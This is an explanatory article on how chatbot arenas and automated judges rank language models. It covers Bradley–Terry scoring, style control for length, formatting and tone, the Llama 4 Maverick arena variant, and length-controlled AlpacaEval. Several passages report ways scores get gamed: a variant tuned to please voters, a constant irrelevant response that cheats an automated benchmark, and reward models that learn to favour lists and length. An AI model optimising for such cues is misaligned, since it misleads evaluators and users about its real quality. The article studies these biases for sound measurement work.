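Chatbot arena operators usually have no answer key, unlike researchers who plant errors in answers, because visitors ask whatever they like. The operators can only estimate how much votes depend on length, formatting and tone, and then adjust the ranking.

### From a prompt to a vote

The best-known arena opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project of UC Berkeley and the LMSYS group. It became a company, LMArena, in 2025 and is now called Arena. In the procedure described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a visitor types any prompt and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor votes for one answer, "tie" or "both are bad", and can keep chatting before voting if undecided. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes on more than 50 models.

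The site reveals the models' names after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ* only votes cast before then count towards the ranking. Anonymity matters because labels can change preferences, as they did with the newspaper columnist's moral advice. Some visitors try to get around the anonymity by asking the models who made them. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company discards votes from these conversations, which make up less than 4% of the total.

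Voters get no instructions about what to reward. Chiang and colleagues chose paired votes because so many different people were unlikely to apply the same grading rubric. One visitor may vote for the correct answer and another for the funnier one, and the ranking combines both votes.

### The Bradley–Terry model

A raw win rate would be unfair to a model that mostly meets strong opponents. Arenas therefore use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every competitor a strength $\beta$ and assumes that

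$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Two equally strong models each win half the time, and a model whose strength $\beta$ is 1 higher than its opponent's wins 73% of the time. Only differences in strength affect win rates, so an arena fixes one model's score and measures the others relative to it. Arenas usually report scores on the Elo scale, which multiplies $\beta$ by $400/\ln 10$, or about 174. On that scale, a lead of 100 points gives an expected win rate of 64%.

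The strengths come from a logistic regression. Each battle $i$ supplies one row of data, $X_i$, with +1 in the column of the model on the left, −1 in the column of the model on the right and 0 everywhere else. The outcome $Y_i$ is 1 if the left-hand model wins and 0 if it loses. The regression finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable, which means minimising

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[Y_i \log p_i + (1-Y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big], \qquad p_i = \sigma(X_i^\top \beta).$$

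The arena shows some pairs of models more often than others, so Chiang and colleagues give more weight to battles between rarely shown pairs. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. Models with similar scores therefore often share a rank, and a small change in their scores can separate them.

### Adding style to the model

By the summer of 2024, the ranking had begun to look odd. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model from OpenAI, was doing surprisingly well, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users' experience suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced an adjustment called *style control*, which adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

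$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot Z).$$

$Z$ contains the four differences between the two answers in length in tokens (the word fragments that models process) and in numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. $\gamma$ contains one coefficient for each difference. The regression estimates $\beta$ and $\gamma$ together. Their effects can be separated because a model's answers vary in length and layout between prompts. If models tend to win more often when their answers happen to be longer than their rivals', the coefficient for length is positive.

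This is almost the same as the simple model of a judge who adds up cues, except that an arena has no measure of the target trait. The term $\beta_A - \beta_B$ takes its place and includes everything about the two models that wins votes, apart from the four measured features. Unusual charm, for example, still raises a model's $\beta$.

A difference of 20 tokens is trivial between long answers but large between short ones, so LMSYS measures length differences in proportion to the total:

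$$\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}.$$

For answers of 500 and 520 tokens, the size of this difference is 20/1020, or about 0.02. For answers of 20 and 40 tokens, it is 20/60, or about 0.33. LMSYS treats the formatting counts the same way, then puts all four features on a common scale so that their coefficients are comparable.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
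|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest effect. If the common scale is in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer that is one standard deviation longer wins 56% of the time against an equally strong model, which is worth about 43 rating points. One standard deviation more lists gives a win rate of just under 51%. The formatting coefficients are two to four times as large when the regression leaves length out. Longer answers tend to contain more formatting, so some of the effect of length is then counted as an effect of lists and bold type.

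For example, if model A beats model B 60% of the time and its answers are typically one standard deviation longer, A's unadjusted lead is $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$, or 70 points. Adjusting for length removes about 0.249 of this, leaving 0.156, or 27 points. If their answers were equally long, we would expect A to win 54% of the time.

### Which models rose and fell

Forty points can move a model many places when scores are close. In August 2024, five models shared sixth place before the adjustment and ranged from 4th to 18th after it. The table gives their ranks with different features in the regression, and also includes Claude 3 Opus, which started much lower.

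| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The announcement says that Llama-3.1-405B also rose "substantially", but it stayed sixth overall after the full adjustment and rose only from fourth to third on a subset of hard prompts. On the same subset, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to joint first and GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh. OpenAI's chatgpt-4o-latest stayed at the top of both lists, so high ranks were not due to style alone.

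Adjusting for formatting alone lifted Claude 3 Opus by eight places, while adjusting for length alone lifted it by only two, even though length has the largest coefficient. A model's gain depends on both the coefficients and how unusual its style is. The formatting coefficients in the formatting-only regression also include some of the effect of length. These figures therefore don't show that Opus lost votes because it used too few bullet points.

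LMSYS acknowledges that the analysis is observational, so some of the apparent effect of length may be an effect of quality. For example, a model that works through a problem step by step may write a longer answer and also be right more often. The group said it hoped to run randomised trials. Whether the adjusted ranking is better than the original is a separate question.

Voters' preference for longer answers seems to have persisted. The style coefficients were fairly stable over time in LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers 140,000 battles from April to July 2025. *RSI Arena* (2026), which describes a separate arena using the same method, estimates the length coefficient at 0.169 in one stage of voting and 0.394 in another. Both estimates are imprecise and compatible with the original 0.249. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) fits a similar model to votes from the French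 arena Compar:IA.

### Tone and emoji

By April 2025, newer models had begun to sound more emotional, and the arena's researchers wondered whether this was winning votes. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues counted the emoji in each answer and had a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sort the chatbots' tone into five classes. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic, "neutral" meant calm and factual, and "very negative" included anger and sarcasm. They told Gemini to ignore the user's messages and judge only the chatbot's manner. The table gives the coefficients from a regression with all the features and from one with only emoji and tone.

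| Feature | All features | Emoji and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold | 0.0135 | – |
| Emoji count | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

Friendly answers gained votes, while neutral and mildly negative ones lost them. Emoji made almost no difference once the regression controlled for tone. If answers full of emoji do well, it is probably because they are also cheerful or long.

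Chen and colleagues call the effect of positive tone strong, but its coefficients are much smaller than the coefficient for length. This comparison may understate the effect of tone. If the tone features are also measured in standard deviations, a rare tone can have a small coefficient and still have a large effect on votes for the few answers that use it.

The researchers also report that answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These win rates look more impressive than the coefficients, but they aren't adjusted for length or for which model wrote the answer. If the best models also write the most positive answers, some of the wins that seem due to tone are due to the models' skill.

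Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this happens when a user asks for an insult, with a prompt like "Roast me", and a polite answer would fail the task. In such cases tone is part of the answer's quality, but the regression still counts it as style.

When the regression included all the features, xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. The experimental Maverick had already caused an argument about what the arena was measuring.

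### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Maverick in April 2025, and an entry called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" reached second place in the arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. That entry was a different model from the one Meta released. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* recounts that people who used the released model noticed it lacked the arena version's expressive, emoji-filled style.

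Meta had labelled the entry as experimental but, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, had not pointed out that the result didn't apply to the freely available model. AINews reproduced a Meta spokesperson's statement to TechCrunch that the entry was a "chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LM Arena".

LMArena replied on 8 April that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to add the released version to the arena and said it would update its rules. Those rules had not expressly forbidden customised models, as heise online notes.

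The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that in the published battles, the experimental version of Maverick consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers than its rivals and often used emoticons. The released version ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user who found it in 32nd place.

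The gap between 2nd and 32nd place can't be attributed to style alone, because Meta has not said everything it changed between the two models, and the content of their answers may also have differed. The experimental model's fall after adjustment for style and tone suggests that these won it some votes, but does not show how many. Emoji attracted the most comment, but by Chen and colleagues' estimates they probably helped the model less than the length of its answers did.

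Arena has since tightened its rules. The 30 April 2026 version, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a developer who wants an early public score to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it. A model first tested anonymously gets only a preliminary score until enough people have voted on it after its release.

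These rules prevent a developer from advertising one model's score and releasing another, but not from training the released model to please voters. Developers may test several variants anonymously before choosing which to release, and the arena shares conversation data with them to help them improve. Style control makes it less rewarding to tune a model's length and formatting, but not to tune aspects of its manner that the four features don't measure.

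### An arena that adjusts for waiting time

The data company Scale AI built its arena, *SEAL Showdown* (2025), into an ordinary chat application. Registered users talk to a model of their choice, and the application occasionally offers them a comparison. If they accept, they see one answer from their current model and one from another, with the models' names hidden. They can decline only before the answers appear, so they can't skip a comparison because they dislike the answers.

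Longer answers did well here too. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%, with ties presumably making up the rest. These are raw win rates, so they also reflect how good the models that write long answers are. Nearly 89% of the users had a college degree, so the preference for long answers is evidently not limited to people with little education.

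Scale's version of the Bradley–Terry model includes a term for whether an answer came from the user's current model and three style terms, for differences in length, number of formatting elements and loading time. The length term uses the raw difference in tokens, so 2,000 against 2,100 tokens counts the same as 100 against 200. The table gives the ranks of some models before and after each adjustment.

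| Model | No adjustment | Loading time | Length | Formatting | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The two Gemini models wrote long answers and lost places when Scale adjusted for length. OpenAI's o3 gained four places from the formatting adjustment. Its output often lacked the codes that the application turns into headings and bold type, so users saw plain text.

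More surprisingly, users tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that people take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but says that some unmeasured difference between the answers could explain the pattern.

One such difference is that a "thinking" model reasons at length before it answers, which takes time and may improve the answer. Adjusting for loading time can then remove credit that the model deserves. When Claude models were compared directly with and without thinking, the thinking versions did better on difficult prompts. Those prompts were too rare to give them a consistent lead overall, so the adjustment may have unfairly lowered Opus 4.1's thinking version by some places, but probably not all five.

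### What the leaderboards adjust for in late 2026

Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. The text leaderboard has shown the style-controlled ranking by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena*. In August 2025, Arena switched the search leaderboard's default back to the plain Bradley–Terry model, without style control, after noticing that style affected votes differently there. Its changelog lists no reversal up to late October 2026. The leaderboard history Arena released in 2026 contains no style-controlled version for coding, images or video.

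Tone doesn't seem to be part of the default adjustment. Chen and colleagues said in April 2025 that they would soon add sentiment control to every category of the leaderboard, but the style control data LMArena released that July contain only length and formatting counts. *RSI Arena*, which modelled its own adjustment on Arena's in October 2026, also uses the original four features. So a model can probably still gain places on the default ranking by sounding enthusiastic.

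Arena added two other corrections in May 2026, when it began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles. In these votes, people favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. According to the changelog, the regressions for text, vision, search and document now include a term for each bias.

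The second bias fits a pattern in LMArena's 2025 data. After a vote, a visitor could ask a follow-up question, and the site gave two new models the winning answer as context. Google's Gemini models did better in these later rounds when the previous winner was also a Gemini model. The cause is unclear. A model may continue text more easily in its own style, or the user may already have shown a preference for that style.

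### Manner as part of what people prefer

The arenas treat style as part of human preference, unlike a response's position on the screen, which has nothing to do with its quality. When LMSYS introduced style control, it wrote that for human preference "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". LMArena later listed tone, formatting and emotional resonance alongside helpfulness as components of preference that it wanted to measure. On this view, the extra votes a model gets for explaining things warmly and laying them out clearly are legitimate.

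That is reasonable if the target trait is which answer people would rather receive. A numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, and an adjustment that removes the votes it wins also removes evidence that the model is pleasant to use. But when explaining their adjustments, LMSYS describes the target as a model's "intrinsic ability" and Scale AI as "core model capabilities", and a preference for bold type would bias a measurement of either.

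Publishing both rankings lets readers choose between the two targets, although most will probably look only at the default. Neither ranking can distinguish a list that helps the reader from one that only looks organised, because $\gamma$ is constant within a leaderboard, so a list has the same value in a recipe as in a letter of condolence.

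## What a style-adjusted ranking does and does not measure

A ranking adjusted for length estimates how models would compare if their answers were equally long. This comparison is fair only if the extra words in the longer answers add nothing users need.

### How a model's identity affects the vote

A model's identity affects both the substance of its answers, such as whether they are correct and complete, and their style. Substance and style both affect the vote. Substance also affects style, because a complete answer is usually longer than an incomplete one, and a procedure with eight steps will probably contain a list.

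A *confounder* is a common cause of the two things whose relationship is being measured. Compar:IA, the French government's arena, lets users choose which models to compare. If people mostly chose one model for coding questions, the type of question would affect both which model they saw and how they voted, so adjusting for it would remove a bias. Answer length is a mediator, because the model determines the length, which can then affect the vote. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control*, class a mediator as a "bad control" when the goal is to measure the whole effect of a cause, because adjusting for it blocks part of that effect.

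*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang), Arena's copy of the 2024 style control announcement, calls length a confounder but adds that the definition is partly a matter of interpretation. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) calls length an "undesirable mediator". The second term fits the diagram better, but a regression can't show whether length is undesirable.

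A raw ranking measures the total effect of a model's identity on votes. An adjusted ranking is meant to estimate what epidemiologists call a *controlled direct effect*. *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015* defines this as the average change in the outcome if the cause changed while the mediator stayed at a fixed level. In an arena, this is how votes would change if model A replaced model B and answer length stayed the same.

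A regression can recover this effect only if it accounts for everything that influences both length and the vote. Substance influences both, and an arena doesn't measure it. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) counts a mediator that shares an unmeasured cause with the outcome as a bad control, even for the controlled direct effect, and warns that adjusting for it can make a direct effect appear where none exists.

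### Two models that tie at equal length

Suppose models A and B meet in 100 battles. A's answer is longer in 80 of them, and A wins 60% of those. In the other 20, the answers are equally long and each model wins half.

| Battles | Number | A's wins |
|---|---|---|
| A's answer is longer | 80 | 48 |
| Equal length | 20 | 10 |
| All | 100 | 58 |

A's raw win rate is 58%, which corresponds to a lead of about 56 rating points. Style control attributes A's extra wins to length and predicts a 50% win rate at equal length, so the lead disappears.

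Suppose the extra length is padding. A begins by praising the question and ends by repeating its advice, and some voters mistake this for thoroughness. Without the padding, A would win half its battles, so 50% is the right measure of its substance.

Suppose instead that a user asks how to mend a puncture, and only A says to check the tyre for the thorn that caused it. A's answer is longer because it contains a step the user needs, and cutting it to B's length would make it worse. In this case 58% is the right figure, and the adjustment has removed a real advantage.

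Both cases produce the same table of votes, so no statistical method can distinguish them using only the votes and lengths. The truth may also lie between the two. If half of the effect of length (measured in log-odds) came from useful content, A's win rate without the padding would be about 54%.

The 20 battles at equal length don't answer the question either. The answers may have been equally long because users asked simple questions that left nothing to add. If A's strength is thoroughness on difficult questions, its results on simple ones won't show it.

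### What the length coefficient contains

The same problem can be written as an equation. Let $T$ be A's average lead in the target trait and $L$ its average lead in length, and let voters give these the weights $w_t$ and $w_s$, as in the earlier model of a judge who adds up cues. Let $k$ be the amount of extra substance that tends to accompany each extra unit of length from one battle to another between the same two models. To keep the algebra simple, treat the vote as a numerical score. Then

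$$\text{raw lead} = w_t T + w_s L, \qquad \text{length coefficient} = w_s + w_t k.$$

The coefficient combines voters' liking for length itself with their liking for the substance that comes with it. The adjustment subtracts the coefficient times $L$, which leaves

$$\text{adjusted lead} = w_t\,(T - kL).$$

The correct answer is $w_t T$. The adjustment gives this only if longer answers contain no extra substance ($k = 0$) or if the models don't differ in average length ($L = 0$). The table shows the results for $w_t = 1$, $w_s = 0.5$ and $k = 0.5$.

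| Why A's answers are longer | $T$ | $L$ | Raw lead | Adjusted lead | Correct lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They are more complete | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| They are padded | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

In the second row, the adjustment ranks A below an equally good rival. Extra length usually adds some substance in these battles, so the length coefficient is large, but A's habitual padding adds none. The adjustment handled padding correctly in the example of the two tied models because the coefficient there reflected only a preference for length.

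The correct lead lies between the raw and adjusted leads in both rows. This always holds if voters like length for its own sake and longer answers also tend to be better. But a model may ramble on questions it can't answer correctly, so that its longer answers are worse. Then $k$ is negative, and the raw and adjusted leads are both too favourable to the model that writes more.

Adjusting for a mediator can also make a lead larger. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, simulated data in which education lowers the risk of breast cancer by reducing smoking but raises it in other ways. Education raised the risk by 2 percentage points in total, but by 13 points after they adjusted for smoking, because the adjustment removed the path that lowered the risk. Similarly, a model with good but terse answers gains votes for its substance and loses some for its brevity,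 and style control removes only the loss.

Smit and colleagues stress that whether an adjustment is an over-adjustment depends on the effect being estimated. The terse model's larger adjusted lead is wrong as a measure of which answers users preferred, but it may be closer to the truth about how the model would do if it wrote as much as its rivals.

Style adjustment can also change Bradley–Terry scores because of a mathematical property of odds ratios. In the earlier example, the weaker system led in style on half of the questions and trailed on the rest, and its win rate was 38% instead of 31%. A regression that includes style recovers the 31%, so the gap between the two systems widens even though neither has an advantage in style on average. A change in a model's score after adjustment therefore doesn't always mean that style was helping or hurting it.

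### Where the estimate comes from

The effect of length can be estimated from arena votes only if length differences vary between battles. If model A's answers were always longer than model B's by the same amount and A won 60% of the time, the regression would fit the votes equally well whether it attributed all of A's lead to strength or all of it to length. Adding more models helps little if each model's answers stay close to that model's typical length, because a preference for length then looks almost exactly like a difference in strength.

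*JudgmentBench* (2026) asked people to choose between outputs constructed to be of higher and lower quality. The better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so length and quality hardly varied independently. People preferred the better output 66.9% of the time, but they could have been choosing by length. In a follow-up, the researchers had the weaker outputs rewritten to be longer than the better ones. They acknowledge that this still doesn't isolate length, because rewriting an output to a word count can change its quality.

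In a large arena, the estimated effect of length comes mostly from battles in which the length gap between two models differs from their usual gap. The arena then applies that estimate to the usual gaps, which may have other causes. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six judges scored sets of answers from two models against a list of criteria. Among answers to the same question, longer ones scored higher (median correlations of 0.60 to 0.74) because answers that met more criteria were longer. But one model wrote about 520 characters per answer and the other about 230, and their average scores were almost the same (0.875 and 0.868).

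These judges didn't reward length itself, but a length coefficient estimated within questions would still be clearly positive. Using it to adjust the two models' scores would put the wordier model well below the other, even though the two are equal. Arena voters have no list of criteria and may reward length itself, so this error could be smaller in an arena.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The idea of adjusting for length this way came to chatbot arenas from AlpacaEval, an automated benchmark. A model answers 805 fixed instructions, and a version of GPT-4 judges each answer against one from a baseline model. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the baseline.

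Dubois and colleagues showed how easily a model could raise its score by writing more. When they told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, it won 64.3% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers. When they told it to be concise but include all the necessary information, it won 22.9%.

They fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{length}_m - \text{length}_b}{\text{s.d. of the difference}}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right).$$

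The first part, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, is the difference in strength between the model $m$ and the baseline $b$. The second is the effect of length. It uses the function tanh, which levels off, so a huge difference in length has little more effect than a large one. The third adjusts for the difficulty of each instruction $x$, since the baseline may be better at coding, for example, than at other tasks. To get the *length-controlled win rate*, the researchers set the length difference to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all 805 instructions. Arena's style control uses the same length coefficient for all models, but this regression fits a separate one, $\phi_m$, for each model.

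After the adjustment, GPT-4 Turbo scored 51.6% when told to be detailed and 41.9% when told to be concise. The concise answers may still have scored lower because they left out useful information, or because the adjustment was incomplete. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places.

Dubois and colleagues also found a way to inflate the length-adjusted win rate. They kept GPT-4's answers where they were much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut all the others to a few characters. GPT-4 then lost nearly always with the short answers and did well with the uncut ones. The regression attributed the losses to brevity and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length, but the real win rate was 3.7%. Penalising large length coefficients reduced the predicted figure to 12.2%. The trick works because substance affects style, and cutting an answer removes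 its content as well as shortening it.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, studied why longer answers did better on AlpacaEval. GPT-4 answers that contained the same text three times won less than half of their comparisons with the originals. Answers written to be detailed beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that length affects the verdict mainly by adding information. The repetition test shows that the judge doesn't only count words, but repeating a whole answer is an obvious fault, and subtler padding might still succeed.

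They nevertheless propose comparing each answer with a baseline answer of similar length. This avoids using a regression to predict results at equal length, but it still holds length, the mediator, fixed. A model that is better because its answers are more thorough gets little credit for that.

### Whether agreement with another ranking is validation

The main evidence for the length-controlled score was its agreement with Chatbot Arena. Across 38 models, the adjustment raised the rank correlation between the two rankings from 0.94 to 0.98, but the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

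Dubois and colleagues used the arena as a "silver standard" and acknowledged that its voters may rely on surface features. Their comparison predates style control, so the arena's ranking still included any votes that models had won through length. The higher correlation suggests that the GPT-4 judge had favored long answers more than the human voters did. It is good evidence that the adjusted score predicts votes, which is useful because votes are slow and expensive to collect, but much weaker evidence that the score measures quality, because two preference rankings can agree by sharing a bias.

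*Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between LLM judges' preferences and more concrete measures of alignment. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), a program that gave the same irrelevant response to every instruction reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. Removing one confounding cue, such as length, therefore doesn't make a score valid.

### 137,293 votes from the French arena

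A better test is to compare raw and adjusted rankings with benchmarks that don't depend on preferences. *What Wins a Vote?*, published in September 2026 by Simonas Zilinskas of Compar:IA and two researchers at Université Paris Dauphine-PSL, does this with 137,293 French-language votes on 116 models. The researchers excluded ties. They also reconstructed what each user had seen when voting, because about 11% of the conversations continued after the vote.

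The measured features are formatting, length, readability, sentence structure and vocabulary variety. Vocabulary variety is the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words, so it doesn't automatically fall as an answer gets longer. For each feature, the table shows how much an answer's odds of winning rise for each standard deviation by which it exceeds its rival. All estimates control for which models wrote the answers.

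| Feature | On its own | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

In an otherwise even battle, a 16.8% increase in the odds of winning gives a win rate of 54%, and an 11.0% increase gives just under 53%. The estimate for lists falls by nine tenths from the first column to the last, where it is no longer statistically significant. As in Arena's data, the estimate for each feature includes effects of related features that the regression leaves out. The estimates for bold and vocabulary variety changed least across versions of the analysis.

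Vocabulary variety is hard to classify as style or substance. An answer may use more distinct words because the writing is livelier, or because it makes more specific points and needs technical terms. The association remained when the researchers excluded capitalised words to remove most names, but they avoid calling this variety richness of vocabulary.

The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43. By default, Compar:IA's public leaderboard uses a simpler adjustment for length and formatting. On 27 July 2026, that adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

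Many people would find a ranking with GPT-5.3 at the top more believable. The researchers call this face validity, which means only that the result fits what people already expected. Other parts of the adjusted ranking looked odd. For example, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed fourth while the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 15th to 27th.

The comparison with benchmarks does not support the adjustment. The table shows the rank correlation between each version of the ranking and seven capability benchmarks.

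| Benchmark | Models | Raw | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

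Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks, but the confidence interval for every change included zero. The seven declines are weaker evidence than seven independent results would be, because the comparisons use the same votes and many of the same models. The data are compatible with a small improvement, no change or some harm. They also provide little evidence about the most striking moves in the ranking, because the broadest benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index, had no matching scores for GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium.

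When the researchers compared their rankings with LMArena's instead, adjusting for formatting slightly raised all four correlations, though again every interval included zero. The adjustment therefore looked slightly better when checked against another preference ranking, but slightly worse when checked against tests of capability.

Style control made just as little difference in *RSI Arena*, which collected votes on ten models that AI agents had trained from the same base model. Benchmark progress correlated at 0.73 with the raw ratings and 0.72 with the style-controlled ones.

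The adjusted ratings in that arena still correlated with a model's median answer length, at 0.72 compared with 0.78 before the adjustment. One model, whose median answer was 61 tokens long, came last even after style control. After its agent received the votes and three more days for training, the median grew to 508 tokens and the adjusted rating rose from 207 points below a reference model to 35 points below it. The very short answers had probably left out things that users wanted, which is a defect of substance. The regression may also underestimate how much voters dislike very short answers.

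### Style as bias and style as quality

Compar:IA's operators lean towards treating style as a bias. In *compar:IA* (2026), they note that longer, more confident or more conversational answers may win even when the information is no better, and that some users may not read both answers before voting. But they say these effects are hard to separate from genuine preference.

Voters may rely on layout until they have better evidence, and the votes from longer conversations seem to fit this view. In the full model, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when users voted after a single question, but only 3.1% higher odds when they had asked at least one follow-up question. The association with vocabulary variety hardly changed (16.2% and 13.7%). Voters can see bold type at a glance, but they have to read an answer to notice its vocabulary.

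However, only 11% of the battles had a follow-up question, and users chose whether to ask one. People who continue a conversation may have harder questions or already be more careful readers. Bold text can also be more useful in a first answer, where it helps a reader find the main points, than in later ones.

Other results suggest that voters' style preferences partly reflect quality. Answers with code blocks won more often on coding questions (+13.1%) and less often on writing tasks (−6.1%), as one would expect if voters reward useful formatting. Bold text helped with explanations and summaries but not detectably with translations, where there is little reason to emphasise anything. These differences are tentative because the researchers sorted the questions by keywords and never checked how accurate the sorting was. Length mattered much more when the answers were short (+44.6%) than when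 they were long (+6.3%). Extra words are more likely to add something necessary to a short answer, but they are also easier to notice there.

The researchers also found that models that use more formatting tend to have higher raw ratings (a correlation of 0.60). Better models may organise their answers better, or formatting may have raised the ratings. Since the ratings come from the same votes, the correlation fits both explanations. The researchers write that separating them requires varying the presentation at random while keeping the content fixed.

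Until then, they advise arenas to publish the raw and adjusted rankings side by side and to state what the adjustment removes. They treat the gap between a model's two ranks as a measure of how much its position depends on presentation, not of how much the raw rank was inflated. If voters like length and formatting for their own sake and these also tend to accompany better content, the right score should lie between the two. That range is useful for a model ranked fifth on one list and seventh on the other, but it leaves the right rank for GPT-5.3, which is 47th on one and first on the other, almost entirely uncertain.

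## Language models and reward models as judges

Developers can't wait for arena votes every time they change a model, so they often have another language model compare the answers, as AlpacaEval does with GPT-4. These judges favour length and layout as people do, often more strongly. They also respond to cues that matter less to people, such as the order of the answers and how predictable their wording is.

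### How a model reaches a verdict

An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted with a question, two answers labeled "A" and "B", and an instruction to pick the better one. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, so a researcher can compare the probabilities of "A" and "B" or read the letter the model writes. Because the model reads one answer before the other, their order can affect the verdict.

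A typical *reward model* instead reads a question and a single answer, and outputs a score. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. They usually fit the scores with the same Bradley–Terry model that arenas use, but estimate a strength for each answer instead of each competitor. The reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect its verdict, but their length and layout can.

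Reward models' training data record which answer won but usually not why. If winning answers contain more lists, a reward model can fit the data better by scoring lists higher, whether or not the lists were why those answers won. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the training data of several widely used reward models. When only one answer in a pair had a list-like structure, that answer won 65.5% of the time.

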